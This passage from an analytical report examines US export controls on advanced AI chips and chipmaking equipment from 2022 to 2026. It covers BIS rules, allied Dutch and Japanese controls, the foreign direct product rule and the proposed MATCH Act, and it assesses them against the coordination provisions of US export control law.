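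Interagency partners are other US departments, so the reply does not show that a proposal had reached Wassenaar. The reply still went further than the 2022 rule, in which BIS promised only to react if a regime acted. BIS also labeled its restrictions on these machines national security controls, which it normally uses for items on the Wassenaar list. It was therefore treating the machines as though Wassenaar members had already agreed to control them.

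BIS again relied on urgency to explain why it could not wait for Wassenaar. By then the argument was weaker for the machines on the original list, because the controls on them had been in force for a year, the public had commented, and BIS had no more stockpiling to prevent. The argument still worked for the machines BIS was adding.

This was the first chip rule BIS issued after the main partners had acted. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment had taken effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. They did not fully match the American controls. One commenter pointed out that no ally had told its citizens that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to helping a weapons programme. BIS did not dispute this, and it revised the American restriction to interfere less with Americans working for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. This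 helped allied toolmakers with American staff, but the American and allied rules still differed.

BIS claimed to have taken a "scalpel approach" and to have used the narrowest restrictions possible. It published answers about the foreign supply of particular machines, and narrowed or dropped some controls as a result. It also invited comments on any changes in foreign availability since the first rule, but it had not published a baseline for measuring them.

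### December 2024: memory, machines and 140 names

On 2 December 2024 BIS added eight entries to its control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The changes covered more chipmaking machines, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Without this memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time.

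BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* explains that BIS aimed to weaken China's ability to make advanced chips that it could use in weapons, AI and advanced computing. The rules took effect at once, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of them.

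High-bandwidth memory is a difficult case under the Act. Two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and South Korea had announced no matching control. If BIS had restricted only Micron, the American maker, Chinese buyers could have gone to the other two, which is the problem described in paragraph (6). BIS avoided this by applying US rules to the Korean products, which made the control more effective but left it unilateral.

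For chipmaking machines, BIS exempted a group of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from important parts of its new rules on foreign-made goods. This was a form of coordination, but it took place outside the regimes that paragraph (5) mentions.

Six weeks later, BIS issued a rule for the factories that make and package chips for other companies. BIS said the rule answered requests for clearer checking procedures (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule requires a factory to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips, unless an approved designer ordered them or the factory can show otherwise. The largest of these factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so BIS was relying on foreign companies to do much of the checking.

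### The AI diffusion framework

The framework of January 2025 reached much further than the earlier rules, which had restricted sales to China and to places from which chips might end up there. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, BIS created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, revised its programme for approved data centres, and introduced controls on the model weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Model weights are the numbers that developers set during training.

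The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely exempted 18 close partners, kept the strictest treatment for countries under arms embargoes, and limited how many chips the rest of the world could buy. Countries facing those limits included Poland and Portugal, which belong to both the EU and NATO. BIS wrote that the changes would encourage "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

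No partner had a worldwide licensing system like this one. Paragraph (5) calls for coordination with the regimes, but BIS had instead sorted their members into different classes of customer. Foreign availability was a smaller problem, because buyers in most countries still had no good alternative to American AI chips. But a worldwide licence requirement is hard to describe as a "limited" use of unilateral controls. BIS's best answer is that smugglers can route chips through almost any country, so a control on sales to China has to cover sales to many other countries.

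BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025, 120 days, to start complying with most of the rule. Comments were due the same day, which left little room for correction. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The notice and the replacement both took 18 months.

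In November 2026 BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for chips and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS exempted sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. A Japanese company that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia apparently gets no such exemption. In its press release, BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in other countries, and did not mention allied controls.

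### The H20 letter and the revenue share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the thresholds of October 2023. Officials left those thresholds unchanged and used section 4813(a)(15) of the U.S. Code, which lets them tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish it, and the public learned of the H20 restriction when Nvidia told its investors.

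A letter can stop a shipment within days, which is useful when officials discover a specific threat. But in this case BIS published no explanation to compare with the Act, and so no account of what other countries were doing, whether Huawei could fill the gap, or what the restriction would cost.

In July the government told Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. BIS did not issue a rule setting out the arrangement.

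The payment to the US government makes it harder to say which security interest the control was protecting, because a payment does not make a dangerous sale less dangerous. If officials had found the risk acceptable and were only claiming a share of the profit, as a defender could argue, the government would have to explain why the chip still needed a licence.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The next relaxation did appear as a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X qualified as well as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

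- the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for those customers;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will check each shipment, if necessary by testing a sample, before it leaves the country.

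Under the limit on shipments, China can get at most one chip for every two that go to American customers.

These conditions protect buyers in the United States. BIS did not mention allies in its explanation, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States. A company that wants to ship the same chip to China from Japan or Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial.

This restriction probably explains how the government collects its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips have to enter the United States for testing. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US government raised tariffs on semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds alongside the new policy. The tariff would then be due before the chips go on to China.

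The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave American leadership in AI as its reason for the rule. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This kind of reason has a basis in the Act, since paragraph (3) of section 4811 treats technological leadership as part of national security. BIS also classed the rule as significant, unlike the October 2022 rule, but the preamble has no estimate of what the sales would earn American companies or how much computing power they would give China.

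### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The affiliates rule of September 2025 closed a loophole by covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. But it applied to subsidiaries in any country, including some that allied governments consider their own, such as Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent was on the list. It also restricted ordinary goods that a subsidiary could easily buy elsewhere.

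The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027. In its latest notice, issued more than a year after the rule, the bureau gave no reason for the extension and wrote that it had not yet considered the public comments.

The reason seems to be negotiations with China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the two countries' truce. On 9 November China's Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months. The ministry said this carried out the results of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Act tells the President to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing controls, but here the United States was coordinating the suspension of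 a control with the government of the country it was aimed at.

### The rules against the provisions

The marks in the table are judgements based on the public record, and "Unknown" means that the record is inconclusive. The last column sets a higher standard than the Act, which requires a process for assessing foreign availability but not a published assessment for every rule. The column on cooperation counts efforts made before or after a rule, because section 4812(b)(3) does not specify an order.

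| Measure | Coordination with the regimes, 4811(5) | Effort to secure cooperation, 4812(b)(3) | Limits on unilateral use, 4811(6) | Published availability assessment, compare 4813(a)(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Not met | Met for equipment, unknown for chips | Met for chips, partly met for equipment | Not met |
| October 2023 rules | Partly met | Met for equipment, unknown for chips | Partly met | Partly met |
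| December 2024 rule | Partly met | Met for equipment, unknown for memory | Partly met | Not met |
| AI diffusion framework, January 2025 | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met |
| H20 letter, April 2025 | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | Not met |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | Not met |

Some of these marks are debatable. The October 2023 rules get partial credit for coordination because BIS said it was seeking regime agreement and Wassenaar members adopted some controls on equipment for electronic components that December. If those controls were largely unrelated to the American ones, the credit is too generous. A reader who accepts diversion as a specific threat could raise the diffusion framework's mark on unilateral use to "partly met". The H200 rule loosened a control, so it conflicts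 less than the other rules with the Act's preference for restraint.

### Do the rules fit the Act?

A lawyer defending BIS would start with the provisions in which Congress used "shall". Section 4812(b)(5) of the U.S. Code requires the President to protect American technological advances from unauthorised transfer, particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat. Section 4811 lists preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States among the purposes of controls. Congress wrote only that controls "should" be coordinated with the multilateral regimes. When coordination conflicts with security because waiting for Wassenaar would let China stockpile, it is reasonable to read the Act as putting security first.

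The events of the following year support this defence. BIS restricted chips that had no foreign equivalent, and it gave military reasons for doing so. It did need other suppliers' cooperation to restrict chipmaking machines, and Japan and the Netherlands had their own controls within a year. BIS also changed some definitions when companies told it about foreign competitors. An official who wanted to respect the Act's preference for multilateral controls in an emergency might have acted in much the same way.

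Critics have a stronger case against BIS's conduct after the emergency had passed than for calling the October 2022 rule itself a violation. BIS told the public in 2023 that its controls were in place pending agreement at Wassenaar, but three years later there is still no public sign that the United States proposed its chip thresholds there. BIS also never published the foreign availability assessment that would show whether acting alone still made sense, even though the White House reportedly considered Huawei's progress when it allowed exports of the H200.

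The reversals of 2025 are also hard to reconcile with paragraph (8) of section 4811, which requires an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to meet new threats. BIS can defend a sudden restriction as flexibility. That defence is weaker for a worldwide rule that BIS abandoned two days before companies had to comply. It is also weaker for a chip that needed a licence in April, was likely to get one in July and was subject to a 15 percent charge in August. The government did not attribute these changes to a new threat or to a new agreement with other suppliers.

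Paragraph (6) is a problem for the later measures for the same reason. A control that the government will relax for a share of the revenue, or suspend as part of a trade truce, may still serve a foreign policy interest, and the Act allows controls for that purpose. But collecting 25 percent of the price does not reduce the military dangers that BIS described in 2022. If BIS wants to justify acting alone by those dangers, it needs to show that the H200 and the subsidiaries of listed companies no longer pose them, and it has not published that evidence.

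## Consent and pressure: Japan, the Netherlands and US rules on foreign-made goods

Japan and the Netherlands both adopted controls on chipmaking equipment within a year of the October 2022 rule. American officials had pressed them to do so and could fall back on US law, which lets BIS regulate many Dutch and Japanese machines directly. Whether the allied controls count as cooperation under the Act depends partly on how much that fallback influenced the two governments.

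### The understanding of January 2023 and what followed

Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023, according to press reports at the time. No government published a text, so outsiders could judge its content only from the regulations that Japan and the Netherlands wrote afterwards.

Japan's regulations came first, and from 23 July 2023 they required licences for 23 types of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters can use a simpler general licence for 42 friendly countries and territories. China is not among them, so each sale there needs its own licence. The Japanese government said it was not aiming at any particular country.

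The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023. EUV machines already needed a licence, and the new rules added some deposition machines and ASML's more precise immersion lithography machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer patterns. ASML now needed a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which meant the NXT:2000i and newer models. Overlay is the error a machine makes in placing one layer of a chip on top of another. The Dutch controls did not cover the older 1970i and 1980i for another year, although Chinese factories could use them for fairly advanced chips.

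Both governments later went further:

- In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two newer immersion models. Press reports said that American officials had asked for some of the shipments to stop.
- In September 2024 the Dutch government began to license the 1970i and 1980i as well. Japan added certain electron microscopes for examining chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors.
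- In April 2025 the Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment.

The Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but still introduced its own that year, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). The article describes a relationship that had "mostly bent to US pressure".

### Where the allied controls stop short

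The table compares the main features of the three systems after these changes.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Advanced tools for most stages of chipmaking, and many components | 23 types at first, with later additions | EUV and immersion lithography, some deposition, some measurement and inspection |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence required | No general equivalent | No general equivalent |
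| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories | Off limits to American toolmakers without a licence | Japanese companies may continue | Dutch companies may continue |
| Named companies | Entity List | A list that warns exporters about possible weapons uses | None in the chip regulation |
| China named as a target | Yes, with other countries under US arms embargoes | No | No |
| Usual review policy for advanced Chinese factories | Presumption of denial | Case by case | Case by case |

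Japanese and Dutch officials can treat a factory in Shanghai differently from one in Taiwan even though their regulations name no country, so the omission matters less than it may seem. The regulations do not show how often officials refuse a licence.

The widest gap between US and allied controls is in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, even when they could no longer sell the same machines there. The machines need almost continuous maintenance, so suppliers keep full-time engineers at the factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts. A factory loses money whenever a machine stands idle. Under a control on new sales alone, China can therefore keep using the machines it bought earlier for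 as long as somebody maintains them.

### How US law reaches a machine built in the Netherlands

A hypothetical sale illustrates the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch company builds a deposition machine in the Netherlands and sells it to a Chinese chip factory. One of the machine's circuit boards contains a small processor that an American firm designed and TSMC made in Taiwan.

1. BIS first counts the American parts. Under the ordinary rule for China, a foreign-made product comes under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The processor costs a few dollars and comes from Taiwan, so the machine stays outside this rule.
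2. The direct product rule looks past the processor's value to its manufacture. TSMC made it with etching and inspection tools that are themselves based on American technology. Under the regulations, this can be enough to treat the processor as a product of that technology.
3. In December 2024 BIS extended the chain by one link. For certain chipmaking machines, it is enough that the machine contains such a processor.
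4. The machine must also be of a type that BIS has listed. An old or simple tool drops out here.
5. The destination or the customer must match. One version of the rule covers shipments to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Another covers particular factories on the Entity List, wherever the shipment is going.
6. Finally, BIS checks the country from which the machine leaves. If it has exempted that country, the Dutch company needs no American licence.

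If no exemption applies, the company needs permission from both the US and Dutch governments. Nearly every modern machine contains a chip made with American tools, so steps 2 and 3 exclude very little. In practice, BIS limits the rule by choosing which machines and customers it covers and which countries are exempt.

The Dutch company might ignore the rule, since American inspectors have no powers at a Dutch airport. But according to ChinaTalk, the United States could fine the company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Losing American technology would badly hurt ASML, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's machines. A company without American suppliers, staff or customers would have less to fear, but hardly any maker of advanced chipmaking tools is in that position.

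### The exemption of December 2024

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies the United States might use the direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced equipment. Five months later BIS issued new versions of the rule for chipmaking machines and exempted 33 countries from their main licence requirements. The exemption covered Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

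The exemption was valuable to the Japanese and Dutch governments. An exempt toolmaker deals only with the licensing office in its own capital, where officials know the company and answer to a parliament that cares about its jobs. Without the exemption, the company must also apply to an American agency, under a presumption of denial, to sell a product it built at home. Its government loses as well, because the licence it grants is no longer enough to allow the sale. For a country outside the list, the obvious way to seek the same treatment is to adopt similar controls.

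An earlier and smaller case suggests that the incentive works. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines if they contained any controlled American parts and were going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country had on its own control list. The Dutch government listed both models eleven months later, and ASML then applied to The Hague for permission instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook.

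The Dutch government gave security reasons for listing the machines, and it may have meant them. Those reasons are compatible with wanting to make the licensing decisions itself, because a government that already sees some risk in a sale has more reason to act if doing so also gives it the decision. The United States gave up control over individual licences, so the Dutch could now approve a sale that BIS would have refused.

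The incentive is weaker once a country has the exemption. BIS let the 33 governments stay on the list without restricting servicing or matching every later addition to American controls. It could threaten to remove a country, but that would mean a public quarrel with an ally. In 2025, BIS was still reporting gaps between American and allied controls, and some lawmakers had concluded that the exemption was no longer achieving much.

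### The MATCH Act

Those lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, sponsored it in the House as H.R. 8170. Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer sponsored it in the Senate as S. 4281.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, sets out a timetable that starts on the day the Act becomes law:

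- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the Chinese factories to control.
- Meanwhile they negotiate with "allied supplier countries", meaning any country that makes the listed equipment and is not itself a target. The departments ask these governments to refuse sales of the equipment throughout China, and to refuse both sales and servicing for the listed factories.
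- At 90 days they brief Congress on the talks.
- At 150 days they either certify that every supplier country has complied or name those that have not. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
- If any country has not complied, they must extend US jurisdiction to its equipment, refuse licences for servicing, and prohibit sales to the listed factories.

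The departments may lift the added US controls once an ally has aligned its own. If the ally later weakens its controls, the departments must reimpose the US ones within 60 days. The bill exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate, so Samsung could keep equipping an existing plant there.

The bill also removes doubts a company might raise about jurisdiction. Its definition of an "applicable item" includes foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain chips "presumptively" designed or made with American technology. In the hypothetical case, BIS could presume the link to American technology without tracing how TSMC made the processor.

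The House bill, as introduced, covers all immersion lithography machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It would override the threshold on which the Dutch based their 2023 control, and would replace a licence requirement for certain models with a ban on selling any immersion machine to Chinese-owned factories.

#### A new test of foreign availability

Apart from the items that Congress names, the MATCH Act lets the departments list a machine only if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. This foreign availability test does not count supply from allies. A Japanese etcher is therefore a reason to control Japan's exports too, whereas under the older test in part 768 it is a reason to drop an American control.

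The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines the test more closely. China must be able to meet 75 percent of current demand from all the target countries, and chipmakers outside those countries must be at least as willing to buy its machine as the market leader's. Under Part 768, only military needs count. A Chinese tool that served 70 percent of the country's factories would fail the Senate's test on volume alone, although it could supply far more than any plausible military demand.

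Both introduced versions also require Chinese production to be assessed as of the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not remove a machine from control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in committee three weeks after introducing the bill, drops the fixed date. The departments could then take account of better Chinese tools in yearly reviews.

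#### Three versions of the deadline

ChinaTalk describes the House and Senate bills as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. The texts differ more than that.

| | House, as introduced | House committee text | Senate, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Policy expected of allies | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
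| What triggers US jurisdiction | Any supplier country that has not complied | Any supplier country that has not complied | A certification that diplomacy with that country has failed |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

Under the Senate bill, the departments must certify that they "prioritized and exhausted available diplomatic channels", that the channels failed, and that more delay would materially harm national security. Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch might hesitate to sign such a certification. Under the House versions, the departments need only report that an ally has not complied, which triggers the remaining steps. The Senate sponsors also wrote that a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", is the best and most lasting route.

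Judging by 2023, 150 days would be tight. Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the January understanding, and the Netherlands' took effect after 217. Both governments had already agreed in principle at the start of that period, and their measures were narrower than those the MATCH Act would require. The committee's 240 days would have been enough for both, but only if negotiators had settled the terms on the first day.

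The committee text also lists tools for extending American control, including "removing existing license exemptions" for allied supplier countries, which would withdraw the exemptions they received as a reward in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, but left the core of the bill intact. In June Baumgartner offered another version, apparently for the House defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the 240 days and adds that American officials should identify the equipment "in consultation with" partners and allies.

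### The case for the bill

Supporters cite both effectiveness and fairness. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China cannot make its own advanced chips and probably will not be able to for years. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) also quotes Baumgartner, who wants the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep". FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the aim as closing "the allied gap".

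The fairness complaint is that American toolmakers gave up Chinese business expecting that their foreign rivals would soon have to do the same. According to ChinaTalk, servicing tools in China provides up to 25 percent of a company's income. Lam Research and Applied Materials can reasonably object when Tokyo Electron keeps customers they had to abandon, since the three compete for many of the same orders.

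But the fairness argument applies poorly to ASML, the company that would lose most. No American firm makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML's sales in China don't take business from an American rival. For lithography, supporters have to argue that controls would be effective, and that case is strongest here because China is furthest behind in these machines. The fairness argument matters more for etching and deposition tools, but a joint control on them would deny China less because, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require.

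Even a complete stop to servicing might do less than its supporters hope. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the affected tools would be inoperable within a year, but most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese and could keep maintaining the machines for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Lithography machines regularly need new lasers, usually from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop those companies from delivering them directly. A Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, might meet some of the need.

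ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an interest in that conclusion, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. The argument also depends on how quickly Chinese firms could catch up in lithography, which they have been trying to do for many years.

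### The European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding Dutch export rules. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said that each country should set its own rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, adding that if Congress passed the bill, the Dutch would ask the US administration not to enforce it.

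Four days later the Dutch took their complaint to a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". He also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

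That last claim addresses a secondary complaint from the bill's sponsors. They object more to the equipment and servicing that European controls allow than to equipment that gets past those controls. The two sides disagree about policy here, so better enforcement in Europe would not settle the dispute.

JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. A senior European official quoted in the article said the White House responded to EU complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules as ASML, although the loudest public objections have come from Europe.

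Critics often compare the bill with the failed Soviet pipeline restrictions of 1982, but ChinaTalk doubts the comparison. The Reagan administration acted with little consultation, whereas talks with Japan and the Netherlands had been going on for years. Western European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while a ban on tool sales would hurt particular companies. These distinctions are fair, though Sjoerdsma's remarks suggest that the Dutch now see the issue as a matter of principle as well as a threat to one firm. Toolmakers today also depend more on American components than pipeline builders did in 1982, so defying the US is riskier for them.

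### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so sponsors of other measures like to attach them to it. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) relayed a report that the main package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. China's embassy in Washington responded that it "firmly" rejected such additions and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

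The House approved its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). A month later, three conservative groups urged House leaders to make sure the final act contained the chip measures, which were by then in the Senate's version (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported including the chip bills in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might slip into 2027, according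 to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

As of 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act was still a bill, and its deadline for allies was uncertain. News reports in November put the deadline at 150 days, as in the Senate text, while the House committee had moved to 240. If the defence act became law on 31 December, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the shorter deadline or 28 August under the longer one, before any extension.

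### Is a control adopted under pressure "cooperation"?

Section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing controls consistent with American controls. Congress did not define cooperation or limit the means of obtaining it. The word implies at least that the other government acts, but not obviously that it acts gladly or without considering what the United States might do if it refused. During the Cold War, Congress linked American aid to allied embargoes, and people still described CoCom as cooperation.

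The understanding of January 2023 comes closest to free agreement, though Dutch and Japanese negotiators knew that the United States could use the direct product rule against their toolmakers, as it had against Huawei's foreign suppliers in 2020. BIS had not applied the rule to those toolmakers in October 2022. The two governments chose their own thresholds, declined to name China and did not restrict servicing. Because they could refuse part of the US request without penalty, they made a real decision, and the understanding counts as cooperation on any sensible reading of the Act.

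An exemption offered as a reward is harder to judge because it may amount to a threat. Before October 2023, ASML needed no American licence to ship a 1980i from the Netherlands. BIS created the requirement for some Chinese customers, then offered to drop it if the Dutch put the machine on their own control list. The exemption would leave the Dutch better off than they were under the American rule, but no better off than before it.

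Despite this pressure, the Dutch control of 2024 is still a Dutch measure, since the Dutch government wrote it, decides on licences under it and could repeal it. That is probably enough for section 4812(b)(3), because the provision concerns what other governments do, and most agreements between states involve some pressure. The pressure matters more for how long the control will last. A government that acts mainly to keep an exemption has little reason to go beyond the minimum or to share what it learns about Chinese buyers.

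Imposing controls after a deadline has to be assessed separately for the periods before and after the deadline. During the 150 days, American officials would be seeking cooperation as section 4812(b)(3) describes, and if the Dutch gave in on the last day, the result would formally be a Dutch control. It would depend more on the United States than the 2024 control did, because the committee text would let American officials reimpose their own controls if an ally weakened its policy through its "licensing administration policies or practices". American officials would in effect be supervising how Dutch officials handle individual license applications.

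Once the deadline passes and BIS regulates ASML directly, the control is unilateral because no other government is imposing it. It would not breach the Act, because an administration that had negotiated seriously for five months would have met the duty to seek cooperation, and because Congress would have ordered the extension itself in a later and more specific law.

The MATCH Act would bring back a rule, dropped by ECRA, that officials must negotiate before extending their controls to allied equipment. If the talks failed, BIS would extend the control to the foreign supplier, whereas Part 768 requires BIS to remove an ineffective control when talks with the supplier's government fail.

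The House committee text uses "unilateral" in its own sense. It provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt "unilateral controls" that leave allied controls without "the same practical effect" as American ones. In this sense, a control is unilateral if it binds only American companies, and stops being unilateral once BIS has forced the same limits on everyone else. This fits the concern in section 4811(6) about goods that buyers can get elsewhere, since an enforced American rule would cut off the Dutch and Japanese supply. But it does not fit the words "applied unilaterally" in the same paragraph, which concern who applies the control. If BIS alone applies a control to ASML over the Dutch government's objections, the control is still unilateral, regardless of how many suppliers it covers.

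To enforce the law, BIS would depend on Dutch customs records and Dutch investigators to learn what ASML ships and which machines its engineers repair. The Dutch government has said that it would ask Washington not to use the law, and the request may have some chance of success. ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to do no more than the minimum. The House versions would also keep ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review, so an American toolmaker that wanted stricter enforcement would find it very hard to get a court to order it.

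## What happened after the United States acted alone

Economists can test Congress's warning about unilateral controls with trade and company data. If the warning is right, then after the United States restricts an item that other countries also sell, American sales should fall, foreign sales should rise, and Chinese buyers should end up with nearly as much as before. Economists have measured the first two effects several times. Nobody has measured the third well, because customs statistics mix controlled machines with uncontrolled ones and governments do not publish their licensing decisions in detail.

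### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It matched the lists with a database of suppliers and customers, then compared each affected company with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

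In the 20 days after a listing, the affected companies' shares lost about 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. The average company lost $857 million in market value, and the combined loss was about $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. The companies also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

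The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries.

This is roughly the pattern Congress described, but it is not a test of the chip rules. The listings cover many industries, most came before October 2022, and they restrict sales to named companies rather than a whole country. Crosignani and colleagues also measured the foreign suppliers' total revenue, which includes sales outside China. The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations of lost future profits, and actual losses may have been larger or smaller.

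Two trade studies found that US chip sales to China fell. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) found that after October 2022 the United States exported 56 percent fewer processors to China than trade in other products and with other countries would suggest, based on monthly data from January 2018 to September 2023. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, estimated a 21 percent fall in US chip exports to China, using data from 2017 to August 2024. Both figures probably understate the effect on AI chips, since the customs codes include ordinary processors that remained legal to sell. Many of Nvidia's chips also never appear in US export data because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

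After the government restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter.

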